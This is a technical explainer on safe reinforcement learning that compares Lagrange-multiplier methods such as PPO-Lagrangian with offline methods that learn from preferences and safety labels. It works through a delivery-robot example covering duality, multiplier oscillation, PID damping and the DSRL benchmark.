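# Keeping reinforcement learning within a cost budget: Lagrange multipliers compared with learning directly from preferences and safety labels

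## The problem: earning reward within a cost budget

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as the program that controls a robot or a car, learns how to act from a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures harm such as collisions. The aim is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the cost within a budget. Two families of methods address this mathematical problem. The standard one penalizes cost using a weight, called the Lagrange multiplier, and adjusts that weight during training. A newer one trains the agent directly on recorded behaviour labelled as safer or less safe.

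### The constrained problem

At each time step the agent observes a state and takes an action. For a delivery robot, the state might be its position, its speed and the distance to the nearest pedestrian. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Running the policy for one episode produces a trajectory τ, the sequence of states, actions, rewards and costs.

The designer decides what counts as cost. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robots, adds a fixed cost whenever a robot breaks a speed limit or touches the ground with a restricted limb. In other tasks, the cost grows as the robot moves deeper into a hazardous region.

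Adding up the rewards along a trajectory gives its total reward R(τ), and adding up the costs gives its total cost C(τ). The policy and the environment can both be random, so the totals vary from one run to the next, and the quantities of interest are their averages over all the trajectories that the policy produces. A decision problem with a reward to maximise and a limit on expected total cost is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set it out in the usual form, where d stands for the budget:

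> maximise E[R(τ)] over all policies π, subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ d

Versions of this problem differ. Many methods multiply the reward and cost at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later steps count for less. Tomilin and colleagues also require the limit to hold from every starting state, while Liu and colleagues average over starting states. Other researchers have studied stricter constraints that apply at each step or to almost every trajectory, but Tomilin and colleagues describe the limit on expected total cost as the most widely adopted formulation.

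With a budget, the designer states how much harm is tolerable, and the trade-off between reward and cost is found during training. Without one, the designer could subtract a penalty from the reward for each unit of cost, but would have to guess which penalty keeps harm to a tolerable level, and guess again whenever the task changed.

### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot makes one delivery per episode and can drive fast or slowly. A fast delivery earns a reward of 10 and incurs a cost of 4. A slow one earns a reward of 4 and incurs no cost. The budget is an average cost of 1 per delivery.

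If the robot drives fast with probability p, its expected reward is 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p, and its expected cost is 4p. Reward rises with p, so the best policy uses the largest p that stays within the budget. Setting 4p = 1 gives p = 1/4. The robot drives fast on a quarter of its deliveries and earns 5.5 on average.

Always driving slowly would earn a reward of only 4 and use none of the budget, while always driving fast would earn 10 at four times the permitted cost. The robot can earn the extra 1.5 above the slow policy within the budget only by mixing its two actions.

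The constraint limits only the expected cost, so a single delivery can exceed the budget. In the example, the average cost is 1, but three in four deliveries cost nothing and the fourth costs 4, which is well over the budget. That is acceptable if the cost represents tyre wear or minor scrapes. If it represents something that must not happen on any delivery, the designer needs a limit on each trajectory, and the best the robot can then do is drive slowly and earn a reward of 4.

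### Critics, data and feedback

With two actions and one step, a line of algebra finds the answer. In a realistic task, an action changes which states come later, so its full cost may not appear for hundreds of steps. Most methods therefore train a critic, a function that predicts total future reward, or total future cost in the case of a cost critic, from a state or from a state and an action. Training usually moves the cost critic's prediction at one state toward a target, the cost just incurred plus the discounted prediction at the next state, so the target is itself partly a prediction.

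A cost model predicts only the cost of the current step. An agent needs one only where no instrument or simulator measures that cost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) uses both a cost model and a cost critic. Its constraints are written in ordinary language, so the cost model predicts the cost of each step from the constraint and the situation. The cost critic then learns to predict the long-run total of those predicted costs.

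Most research on safe reinforcement learning is online: the agent acts, observes what follows and updates its policy. The agent may therefore have to collide with things to learn that collisions incur a cost. Offline learning avoids this by training on a fixed dataset, with no new interaction. But the dataset records only what earlier policies did. A new policy that behaves differently will reach situations that the data don't cover, and nobody finds out what happens there until the policy is running.

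For this reason, *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (Gong, Kumar and Varakantham, 2025) adds a second constraint to the CMDP, which keeps the new policy within a set distance of the policy that collected the data. The distance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The paper's method, TraC, approximates the data-collecting policy by behaviour cloning, which trains a network to imitate the recorded actions. This network serves as the reference policy and stays fixed while the new policy trains.

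Offline data may come with a measured reward and cost at every step, or only with human judgements. These judgements can be pairwise preferences, which record which of two pieces of behaviour is better, or binary safety labels, which mark one piece of behaviour as safe (+1) or unsafe (−1). PreSa, the method in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2025), uses both. Its preferences concern only reward, and all its information about safety comes from the labels. PREFINE, the method in the paper of the same name (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026), uses comparisons between safe and unsafe trajectories.

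Verma and colleagues argue that people find it far more natural to say which of two drives was safer than to score one drive at 7.3 out of 10. That seems right, though a comparison doesn't show whether either drive stayed within the budget. A safety label does show this, but two drives with the same label may differ greatly in cost.

### Three meanings of "no cost estimation"

Verma and colleagues describe PREFINE as working "without explicit cost estimation", and similar phrases are common in papers on direct methods, which train the policy itself on preferences or labels. The phrase can mean three things.

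*No cost critic* means that training involves no learned prediction of future total cost.

*No cost model* means that a method doesn't learn to predict the cost of a single step. An ordinary online agent with a Lagrange multiplier already meets this condition, because the simulator supplies the true cost at each step. The agent still trains a cost critic.

*No cost information* is a much stronger claim, because it means the method uses no measured costs at any stage, including data preparation.

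PREFINE has neither a cost critic nor a cost model, but its published experiments do use cost information. Verma and colleagues added up the recorded costs of each trajectory and compared the total with a threshold. They drew 100 high-reward trajectories from those below the threshold as preferred examples, and 20 trajectories from those at or above it as non-preferred examples. TraC also divides its data by total cost. In PreSa's benchmark experiments, Gong and colleagues derived the labels from true costs, using a threshold scaled down to the length of each segment of behaviour. They collected preferences and safety labels from people only in a separate driving experiment, where no true cost function was available.

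The benchmark labels are computed from true costs, so they contain none of the mistakes a human labeller would make. This limits the conclusions we can draw from the benchmark scores, but it isn't a fault in the algorithms, which accept labels from any source. Doing without a critic and a model is also not new. Behaviour cloning on the safe trajectories alone, one of the simplest baselines in the field, needs neither, and it too relies on measured costs to decide which trajectories to keep.

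*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) uses the reverse combination. It fits an explicit cost model to preference comparisons, then trains a policy against that model with a Lagrange multiplier.

Whether a method uses a multiplier is also a separate question. PreSa uses one but learns no cost model or critic. CRPO, an online method in the *CRAX* comparison, has no multiplier but still relies on an estimate of cost. It takes a step to improve reward when the estimate is within the budget and a step to reduce cost when the estimate is over it.

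The table lists what the main families require. The offline families in rows two to five follow Liu and colleagues' grouping of their baselines.

| Family | Must be given | Must learn |
|---|---|---|
| Online primal-dual (PPO-Lagrangian) | An environment to act in, the cost of each step, a budget | Policy, reward critic, cost critic, multiplier |
| Offline Q-learning with a cost constraint (BCQ-Lag, BEAR-Lag, CPQ) | Fixed data with rewards and costs, a budget | Policy, reward critic, cost critic; a multiplier in the two "Lag" methods |
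| Distribution correction (COptiDICE) | Fixed data with rewards and costs, a budget | Policy, and weights that shift the data towards the behaviour of a better policy |
| Sequence modelling (CDT) | Fixed data with rewards and costs, a target reward and cost at run time | A transformer that predicts the next action |
| Cloning of safe behaviour (BC-Safe) | Fixed data with total costs, a budget | Policy |
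| Cost model from feedback, then a multiplier (PbCRL) | Preferences about safety | Cost model, policy, multiplier |
| Direct methods (TraC, PREFINE, PreSa) | Behaviour sorted or labelled by safety, a reference policy; for PreSa also preferences about reward | Policy; for PreSa also a multiplier |

The direct methods have a short list in the right-hand column partly because some of the work has moved to the middle column. Someone has to train the reference policy, and either a person or a measurement of cost has to do the sorting.

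### The DSRL benchmark

Most comparisons between the offline families use one collection of datasets, DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), which Liu and colleagues released in 2023. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it the standard suite, and *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses it for its experiments. TraC's evaluation covers all the DSRL tasks, while Verma and colleagues chose 12 because they had limited computing power.

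DSRL holds 38 datasets, one per task, with more than 75,000 trajectories between them. All of the tasks are simulated:

- SafetyGymnasium supplies 21. In 16 of them a simple robot has to reach a goal, press buttons, push an object or circle an area while avoiding hazards or boundaries. In the other five a walking, hopping or swimming body has to move forward under a speed limit.
- BulletSafetyGym supplies eight, with similar aims, shorter episodes and a wider range of bodies, including a drone.
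- MetaDrive, a driving simulator, supplies nine, which combine three grades of road with three densities of traffic.

Liu and colleagues built the datasets by training agents with established online algorithms while gradually raising or lowering the budget, then thinning out trajectories that were too similar. The remaining trajectories range from cautious to reckless. Four of the seven algorithms in their collection software use a Lagrange multiplier. This matters when comparing the two approaches on DSRL, because a direct method trained on its safe, high-reward trajectories learns partly from the behaviour of multiplier-based agents that had access to the true cost.

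Each method trains and is tested under three budgets per task. In the original protocol these are total costs of 20, 40 and 80 for SafetyGymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 for the other two suites. Liu and colleagues repeat every run with three random seeds, test each policy over 20 episodes and average the results into two scores:

> normalised reward = (policy's reward − lowest reward) / (highest reward − lowest reward)
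>
> normalised cost = (policy's cost + ε) / (budget + ε)

The lowest and highest rewards are those observed for the task, and ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero when the budget is zero. A normalised cost of 1 or less counts as safe. Liu and colleagues put staying within the budget ahead of reward, so in their tables they mark the highest reward among the safe methods only.

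The delivery robot's reward ranges from 4 to 10 per delivery. The best policy within the budget earns 5.5, which is a normalised reward of 0.25, and has a normalised cost of exactly 1. Reckless driving has a normalised reward of 1 and a normalised cost of 4. A policy that respects the budget may therefore be unable to reach the top of the reward scale, and a score of 0.25 may be the best it can achieve.

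Averaging over budgets can also hide a violation. A policy whose total cost is 15 under each of the budgets 10, 20 and 40 has normalised costs of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, which average 0.875. The table would list this policy as safe, although it exceeds the tightest budget by 50%.

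## The case for Lagrange multipliers

The case for Lagrange multipliers is that the designer can set a limit on cost instead of guessing how heavily to penalize it. Training then finds the penalty per unit of cost that keeps the agent within that limit.

This argument accompanied OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated tasks for testing agents under safety constraints. The trade site Packt Hub quoted OpenAI as writing that in constrained reinforcement learning "we pick outcomes, and let algorithms figure out the trade-offs". The paper that introduced the suite, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for research on safe exploration.

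### Penalties set by hand

A designer who guesses the penalty has to train a new policy for each guess, and only finds out how much cost that penalty permits when the run ends. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, point out that the size of a penalty has no straightforward relation to the cost of the resulting policy. Tuning the penalties can therefore be as hard as the learning problem itself.

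Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, compared hand-set penalties with a learned one on six simulated robots. Each robot had to move forward while keeping its average motor torque below 25%, a limit meant to prolong the life of the motors. Three of the six show the range of outcomes (each cell gives torque, then reward):

| Penalty per unit of torque | Swimmer | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
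|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.4%, 94.4 | 37.8%, 2989.5 | 24.6%, 3364.1 |
| 0.00001 | 37.4%, 65.1 | 40.8%, 2462.3 | 28.4%, 3198.9 |
| 0.1 | 32.8%, 16.5 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 13.6%, 823.5 |
| 100 | 2.4%, 11.7 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 17.8%, 266.1 |
| Learned | 24.0%, 72.7 | 26.7%, 1547.1 | 25.2%, 591.6 |

A fixed penalty of 0.1 left the Swimmer well over the 25% limit but restricted the HalfCheetah's movement so much that it earned no reward. The learned penalty brought both robots close to the limit with a useful reward, without retuning between robots.

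The comparison favors the learned penalty more than it appears to. The hand-set values jump from 0.00001 to 0.1, so a designer who tried a few values in between might have done much better. The learned penalty also ended slightly over the limit on three of the six robots, a result Tessler and colleagues count as near feasible. On Walker2d, using no penalty met the limit and earned more than five times the reward that the learned penalty did. The experiment does support the narrower claim that a penalty suited to one task can fail badly on another.

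### The Lagrangian and its dual function

To turn the budget into a price, the method subtracts from the expected reward a charge of λ for each unit of expected cost above the budget d:

> L(π, λ) = E[R(τ)] − λ(E[C(τ)] − d), with λ ≥ 0

The Lagrangian is a policy's expected total reward minus λ times the amount by which its expected total cost exceeds the budget d. A policy that stays under budget therefore receives a bonus instead of a penalty. For a fixed λ, the term λd is a constant, so maximising the Lagrangian over policies is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem in which each step earns its reward minus λ times its cost. Any standard algorithm can work on it.

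The dual function D(λ) is the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy reaches at the price λ:

> D(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ)

For a policy within budget, the penalty term is zero or negative for any λ ≥ 0, so the policy's Lagrangian is at least as large as its reward. D(λ), the maximum of the Lagrangian over all policies, is therefore an upper bound on the best reward available within the budget. The dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest bound.

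The delivery robot from the previous section drives fast with probability p, earns 4 + 6p on average and incurs an average cost of 4p against a budget of 1. Its Lagrangian is

> L(p, λ) = 4 + 6p − λ(4p − 1) = 4 + λ + (6 − 4λ)p

When λ is below 1.5, the coefficient of p is positive, so the best choice is p = 1 and the dual function is 10 − 3λ. When λ is above 1.5, the coefficient is negative, so the best choice is p = 0 and the dual function is 4 + λ. Setting λ = 1 gives a bound of 7, and λ = 2 gives a bound of 6. The two lines meet at λ = 1.5, where the bound is 5.5, which equals the reward of the best policy within the budget.

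The multiplier of 1.5 is also the reward gained per unit of added cost. Switching one delivery from slow to fast adds 6 units of reward and 4 units of cost, so raising the budget from 1 to 1.1 would raise the best achievable reward by 0.15. When someone asks for a slightly tighter limit, the designer can use the trained multiplier to estimate how much reward would be lost.

### Why the duality gap is zero

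The duality gap is the difference between the lowest upper bound and the constrained optimum. It is zero in the delivery example, but this is not guaranteed in general. Standard theory guarantees a zero gap for convex problems that meet a mild condition. In a convex problem, any average of two permitted solutions is also permitted. Safe reinforcement learning is not convex in the policy's parameters, as Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove with a small counterexample in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*.

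Convexity fails, for example, on a route with two junctions. At the first, the robot takes a short cut with probability p. The short cut leads to the second, where the robot enters a crowded alley with probability q and incurs a cost of 1, so the expected cost is pq. If the budget is 1/4, the robot can use p = 1 and q = 1/4, or p = 1/4 and q = 1. Averaging these probabilities gives p = q = 5/8 and an expected cost of 25/64, or about 0.39, which is over budget.

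This problem disappears if we describe a policy by its visit frequencies, meaning how often it takes each action in each state. Suppose the robot tosses a coin before each trip to choose between the two permitted policies. It reaches the second junction on 5/8 of its trips and enters the alley on 1/4 of them. A single policy with p = 5/8 and q = 2/5 produces the same frequencies, and its expected cost is 1/4. So the average of two achievable sets of frequencies is also achievable, and its cost is the average of their costs.

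Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of visit frequencies, so maximising reward within a cost limit is a linear programme. Eitan Altman's 1999 textbook *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* uses this formulation. Paternain and colleagues apply the same idea to continuous states and actions. They treat the best achievable reward as a function of the budget. Mixing the best policies for two budgets gives the average of their rewards at the average of their costs, so this function never curves upwards. Given bounded rewards and the mild condition just mentioned, the duality gap is therefore zero.

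The linear programme would solve the constrained problem without a multiplier, but it needs a variable for every state-action pair, as well as the transition probabilities between states. A robot with a camera has far too many states for that. With a multiplier, a neural network can search for the policy using sampled runs, and the guarantee about the optimum still holds.

The condition is that some policy stays strictly below the budget, which textbooks call Slater's condition. Ding and colleagues regard it as mild, because designers usually know of some very cautious policy. It also limits how high the right price can be:

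> λ* ≤ (best reward within budget − reward of the cautious policy) / (budget − cost of the cautious policy)

Here λ* is a multiplier that minimises the dual function. Always driving slowly earns a reward of 4 at zero cost, so the bound for the delivery robot is (5.5 − 4)/(1 − 0) = 1.5, which happens to equal λ*. If the budget were zero, slow driving would meet it with no slack, and every multiplier from 1.5 upwards would be optimal. An algorithm could then increase the multiplier without limit and still solve the dual problem.

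A neural network brings back some of the gap, because it may be unable to represent the best policy. Paternain and colleagues suppose that the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total error of ε in every state. The value of the dual problem then falls short of the true optimum by at most

> (B₀ + λ*B) ε / (1 − γ)

where B₀ and B bound the reward and the cost of a single step, γ is the discount factor and λ* is the optimal price for a slightly tightened budget. A more expressive network has a smaller ε and therefore a smaller possible loss.

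Paternain and colleagues concede that this result often doesn't cover the networks people use. Such a network typically outputs only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. A delivery robot that chose its speed from a single bell curve could drive at a middling speed, but it could not drive fast on a quarter of its deliveries and slowly on the rest. If middling speeds are worse than the mixture, no value of the multiplier will recover the lost reward.

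### Why no fixed price is enough

Zero duality gap concerns the value of the best policy and does not guarantee that training with the right multiplier will find that policy. With any multiplier below 1.5, the delivery robot does best by always driving fast, at a cost of 4, and with any multiplier above 1.5, it does best by always driving slowly, which leaves the whole budget unused. At exactly 1.5, every p gives the same Lagrangian, so an algorithm that maximises it could settle on always driving fast just as well as on the quarter-time policy.

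Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, call it the "scalarization fallacy" to treat the constrained problem as an ordinary one with a fixed multiplier, even the optimal multiplier. The fallacy also arises beyond toy problems with one decision. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place. Choosing between the available moves with equal probability solves the task. But if both regions have low multipliers, the agent does best by spending half its time in the third place, and if one region has a high multiplier, it does best by always staying there. When the multipliers are exactly balanced, every policy is equally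 good.

They also explain why such cases should be common. An unconstrained problem always has a non-random optimal policy, while a constrained problem often needs randomness to use up its budget exactly. When the constrained optimum is random, a non-random policy must tie with it at the optimal multiplier, so setting the multiplier correctly is not enough to single out the random policy.

A designer could try a penalty that isn't proportional to cost. If the penalty is ρ times the square of the excess over the budget, the delivery robot maximises 4 + 6p − ρ(4p − 1)², and for ρ of at least 0.25 its expected cost settles at 1 + 0.75/ρ. This produces a mixture of fast and slow driving, but a ρ of 1 gives a cost of 1.75, a ρ of 10 gives 1.075, and no finite ρ brings the cost down to the budget of 1. *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a different constrained method, notes that smooth penalties typically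 need an infinitely large coefficient to match the constrained problem exactly, and that large coefficients make training noisier and can make the policy too cautious. Some penalties with a sharp corner at the budget are exact at a finite coefficient. In the delivery example, a penalty of ρ per unit of excess works for any ρ above 1.5, but to choose ρ a designer would have to know the multiplier already or guess high.

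Adjusting the multiplier after every delivery solves the problem differently. Suppose the robot always makes its best response to the current multiplier, which then changes by 0.1 times the difference between the delivery's cost and the budget. A fast delivery raises the multiplier by 0.3, and a slow one lowers it by 0.1. Starting at 1.45, the multiplier goes to 1.75, 1.65, 1.55 and back to 1.45, so the robot drives fast once in every four deliveries. Its average reward is 5.5 and its average cost is 1. The multiplier can stay in the same range only if one fast delivery balances three slow ones, so the average cost matches the budget even though nobody told the robot to drive fast a quarter of the time.

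### One iteration of PPO-Lagrangian

PPO-Lagrangian applies this idea to neural networks. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The Lagrangian version adds a second critic and a price. One iteration has five steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy and records the states, actions, rewards and costs.
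2. The reward critic and the cost critic train on these records.
3. The algorithm computes two advantages for every recorded action. The reward advantage Aʳ is how much more total reward the action brings than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. The cost advantage Aᶜ is the same comparison for cost. The combined advantage is Aʳ − λAᶜ.
4. With λ held fixed, PPO makes actions with a positive combined advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.
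5. The price moves in proportion to the measured violation: λ becomes max(0, λ + η(average cost − d)), where η is a small step size.

Suppose the delivery robot drives fast half the time and the multiplier is 1. Its average reward is 7 and its average cost is 2. A fast delivery has a reward advantage of 10 − 7 = 3 and a cost advantage of 4 − 2 = 2, so its combined advantage is 3 − 1 × 2 = 1, and the update makes fast driving more likely. But the average cost is over budget, so with η = 0.1 the multiplier rises to 1.1. If the robot still drove fast half the time when the multiplier reached 2, the combined advantage would be 3 − 2 × 2 = −1, and the update would make fast driving less likely.

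The fifth step is deliberately small. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the Lagrangian is linear in λ for a fixed policy. Solving for the best λ outright would therefore set it to zero whenever the policy was under budget and to the highest permitted value whenever it was over. Small steps give the policy time to respond, although λ and the policy can still oscillate.

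The Lagrange multiplier responds to the cost the agent actually incurred, while the policy responds to the cost critic's estimate of which actions caused it. A poor critic can therefore push the policy in the wrong direction, but the measured cost will still show the violation and raise the multiplier. This is a safeguard for an online agent, because each new batch of experience checks the last update.

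The method by Tessler and colleagues, usually abbreviated RCPO, differs in that it trains a single critic on the reward minus λ times the cost, so the critic's target shifts whenever λ changes. With separate critics for reward and cost, a change in λ alters only how the algorithm combines their outputs. The single critic is simpler, and adding it to an existing algorithm takes little more than a change to the reward.

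### Two speeds of learning

In principle, solving the dual problem means training a policy until it is the best response to the current multiplier, measuring its cost, adjusting the multiplier and starting again. Paternain and colleagues analyse this procedure and bound the number of adjustments it needs, but each one involves a whole reinforcement-learning problem, which can take a prohibitive amount of computation. PPO-Lagrangian instead adjusts the multiplier after a brief policy update. The justification is a two-timescale argument, in which the multiplier changes much more slowly than the policy. Vivek Borkar used this argument in his 2005 actor-critic algorithm for CMDPs, and Tessler and colleagues extended it to RCPO.

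If the multiplier changes much more slowly than the policy, it stays almost constant while the policy approaches its best response. The multiplier therefore changes as if the policy were always the best response to it. Its updates then amount to gradient descent on the dual function, which is convex even when the policy problem isn't.

The proof requires step sizes that shrink at particular rates. At iteration k, the policy has step size a(k) and the multiplier has step size b(k). Each must sum to infinity over all iterations, so that learning doesn't stall early, and the squares of each must have a finite sum, so that noise dies out. The ratio b(k)/a(k) must also go to zero, so that the multiplier changes ever more slowly relative to the policy. Steps of a(k) = k^(−0.6) and b(k) = 1/k meet all three requirements. RCPO adds a critic and updates it fastest of the three, because the policy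 needs a reasonably current estimate to learn from.

Under these conditions, Tessler and colleagues prove that the policy and the multiplier converge to a fixed point, which may be only a local optimum. To show that this point is within budget, they assume that every local minimum of expected cost is within budget. Without that assumption, the policy could get stuck over budget at a point where every small change increases the cost, and no multiplier, however large, would move it.

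The result also doesn't bound how long convergence takes. Ding and colleagues (2023) object that an algorithm can converge in the limit yet progress arbitrarily slowly, and can exceed the budget at any finite time. They add that two-speed algorithms are sensitive to their settings and hard to tune. So the two-speed argument explains why updating both together can work, but a designer can't use it to decide when to stop training.

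### Guarantees about averages

Natural policy gradient primal-dual (NPG-PD) has a proven convergence rate. Ding and colleagues introduced it in 2020 and extended the analysis in 2022. A natural gradient adjusts the size and direction of each update according to how much the update changes the action probabilities. For a policy that stores separate parameters for each action in each state, the update multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of its combined advantage, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The method updates the Lagrange multiplier at the same time, with a constant step size.

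Assuming exact gradients, with rewards and costs between 0 and 1 per step, Ding and colleagues prove two bounds after T iterations:

> average shortfall from the best reward ≤ 7 / ((1 − γ)² √T)
>
> average excess over the budget ≤ (2/ξ + 4ξ) / ((1 − γ)² √T)

Here ξ is the amount by which some cautious policy stays under budget. Halving the error takes about four times as many iterations. The bounds do not grow with the number of states or actions, and they apply to the global optimum even though the problem is not convex, which makes them considerably stronger than the local result for RCPO.

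The constants are large, however. With γ = 0.9, total discounted reward cannot exceed 10, and the first bound guarantees an average shortfall of 1 only after 490,000 iterations. When the algorithm has to estimate gradients from sampled trajectories, the number it needs grows with the fourth power of the desired precision. Neural networks add an error that depends on how well they represent the policy and its values. Worst-case bounds can be far from what happens in practice, so training will not necessarily be slow, but these bounds guarantee little about a run of ordinary length.

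Both bounds also apply to averages over all the policies produced during training. The second averages the costs before comparing them with the budget, so a policy far under budget can offset one far over it. The delivery robot's four-step cycle has an average excess of zero, even though one policy in every four costs four times the budget. A company that stopped training at that point in the cycle would deploy that policy.

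One way to use the average itself is to have the robot pick one of the stored policies at random before each delivery. Its expected cost is then the average of the policies' costs, which is what the CMDP limits. Storing thousands of networks is impractical, though, and Calvo-Fullana and colleagues warn that averaging the networks' parameters does not average their behaviour. Their method gives the policy the current multiplier as an extra input and keeps updating the multiplier after deployment. They prove that, under standard assumptions, the resulting behaviour meets its long-run limits with probability one and comes within a small margin of the best reward. To update the multiplier, the agent has to keep measuring its costs for as long as it operates.

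Adding a small reward for randomness (entropy regularisation), with weight α, can make a single final policy good enough. In the delivery robot example, the best probability of choosing fast then falls smoothly as λ rises, instead of jumping from one to zero. Each λ therefore has a single best policy, and λ = 1.5 + 0.27α gives the correct one, which chooses fast with probability 1/4. In larger problems the extra reward can also shift the optimum slightly.

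*A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (2021) uses the smoothing from entropy regularisation to bound the error of the policy it returns. Ding and colleagues went further in 2023 with two methods that update the policy and the multiplier at the same speed, one of them using entropy regularisation. They proved that the last policy converges to a constrained optimum. With either method, tightening the budget slightly during training can also keep the last policy within the original budget. These proofs apply to idealised updates and don't cover PPO-Lagrangian, which uses clipped steps and learned critics, so a designer still has to test its final policy before relying on it.

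## Why the multiplier oscillates, and the remedies

As the Lagrange multiplier oscillates, the policy keeps changing, so training may end with a policy that is well over budget. The multiplier oscillates because it responds late to changes in cost and because a small change in it can flip the policy from one extreme to the other.

### The multiplier in the delivery example

The delivery robot's four-step cycle began with a multiplier close to the optimal 1.5. Suppose the robot now starts from 0, with a step size of 0.2, and still makes its best response in every round. A fast delivery costs 3 more than the budget and raises the multiplier by 0.6. A slow one costs 1 less than the budget and lowers it by 0.2. The multiplier runs through these values:

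> 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 1.6, 1.4, 2.0, 1.8, 1.6, 1.4, 2.0, …

The robot exceeds the budget in each of the first three rounds, then settles into the same cycle of one fast delivery for every three slow ones. In each round its policy is either always fast or always slow, so it matches the correct policy only on average.

A smaller step doesn't help much. With a step of 0.02, the multiplier moves within a band of 0.06 instead of 0.6, but the cycle keeps the same proportions. The multiplier also takes 25 fast deliveries in a row, instead of three, to rise to 1.5.

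This happens because the multiplier, as long as it stays above zero, equals the step size times the total past excess cost. To stay near 1.5, it needs a total excess of about 7.5 with a step size of 0.2, or about 75 with a step size of 0.02. The robot never makes up for this excess. Its average cost approaches the budget only because the fixed excess is spread over more and more deliveries.

### Why the multiplier lags behind the cost

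A neural network's policy changes gradually, so it doesn't flip between extremes as the robot's does, but it can still oscillate. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain why by treating the multiplier as a controller, like the one that regulates an oven's temperature. The multiplier is a running total of past errors, which makes it an integral controller, and a badly tuned integral controller overshoots.

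Their analysis builds on work by Platt and Barr from 1988. Let x be the policy's parameters, f(x) the negative of the reward and g(x) the excess of cost over budget. For simplicity, the constraint is that g(x) equals zero. If both updates run continuously, with a prime marking a rate of change, then

> x′ = −∇f − λ∇g
>
> λ′ = ηg

The first line moves the parameters towards higher reward and lower cost at the current price. The second raises the multiplier while cost is over budget. Differentiating the first line and substituting the second gives

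> x″ + A x′ + ηg∇g = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. The last term acts as the spring, pulling the policy back towards the budget. The middle term acts as friction, and its strength depends on the curvature of the reward and the cost. Platt and Barr showed that if A is positive definite, meaning that friction opposes movement in every direction, the system settles at a point that satisfies the constraint. It may oscillate before it settles, at a frequency that depends on η.

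The delivery robot has no friction at all, because its reward and cost are straight lines in p. If the robot adjusts p gradually, and we ignore the limits of 0 and 1, the equations become

> p′ = 6 − 4λ and λ′ = η(4p − 1), so p″ = −16η(p − 1/4)

The solution swings around 1/4 forever. Learning gradually replaces the jumps with a smooth wave, but the robot is still over budget half the time. A smaller η makes each swing last longer but doesn't shrink the swings in p.

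The equations also show that the multiplier trails the cost by a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees. The multiplier rises as long as cost is over budget, so it peaks when cost has come back down to the budget. By then it is well above 1.5, and it pushes cost further down. It reaches its lowest point when cost has climbed back to the budget from below, and the next violation follows. Stooke and colleagues observed the same delay when they trained Doggo, a simulated four-legged robot, to press buttons with a cost limit of 200.

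The two-timescale proofs need the multiplier to change much more slowly than the policy, but Stooke and colleagues point out that a slow multiplier allows many policies to violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect. An agent that learns in the real world incurs the costs of those violations even if its final policy is safe.

### When every policy along the way is wrong

There may be no good moment in the cycle to stop training. An example is the task Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe, in which an agent has to divide its time between two regions and a third place.

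Unless the two multipliers are exactly equal, the agent's best response is to stay in one region or to shuttle between it and the third place. Either way, it never visits the other region, so every policy that training produces this way completely fails one of the two requirements.

Over many rounds, the updates still combine these bad policies in the right proportions. The agent shuttles in two-thirds of the rounds and stays put in the other third, so it spends a third of its time in each of the three places. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a long-run guarantee that relies on this mixing. Average reward falls short of the required level by at most ηB²/2, where B bounds how far the reward from a single step can be from that level. But the guarantee holds only while the multipliers keep changing, and Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that primal-dual methods do not in general converge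 to an optimal policy.

A better rule for setting the multipliers therefore can't solve this problem on its own. The policy also has to respond gradually, or the objective has to change so that a mixture becomes the single best response.

### Adding friction with PID control

Stooke and colleagues keep the Lagrangian and change how the multiplier responds to cost. Their PID controller adds two terms to the usual running total. The proportional term depends on the current excess cost, and the derivative term on how quickly that excess is changing. With coefficients K_I for the running total (the old η), K_P and K_D, the delivery robot's equation becomes

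> (1 + 16K_D) p″ + 16K_P p′ + 16K_I (p − 1/4) = 0

The proportional term damps the oscillation by letting the multiplier fall as soon as the excess starts to shrink, rather than only after cost drops below the budget. With K_I at 0.04 and no derivative term, a K_P of 0.1 is just enough to stop the oscillation, and p settles at 1/4.

The derivative term only adds inertia here, which slows the swings without damping them. It helps in problems where the cost is a curved function of the parameters, because it can then raise the multiplier before a violation grows. Stooke and colleagues warn that the term may also be prone to instability and leave a rigorous analysis of the three coefficients to future work.

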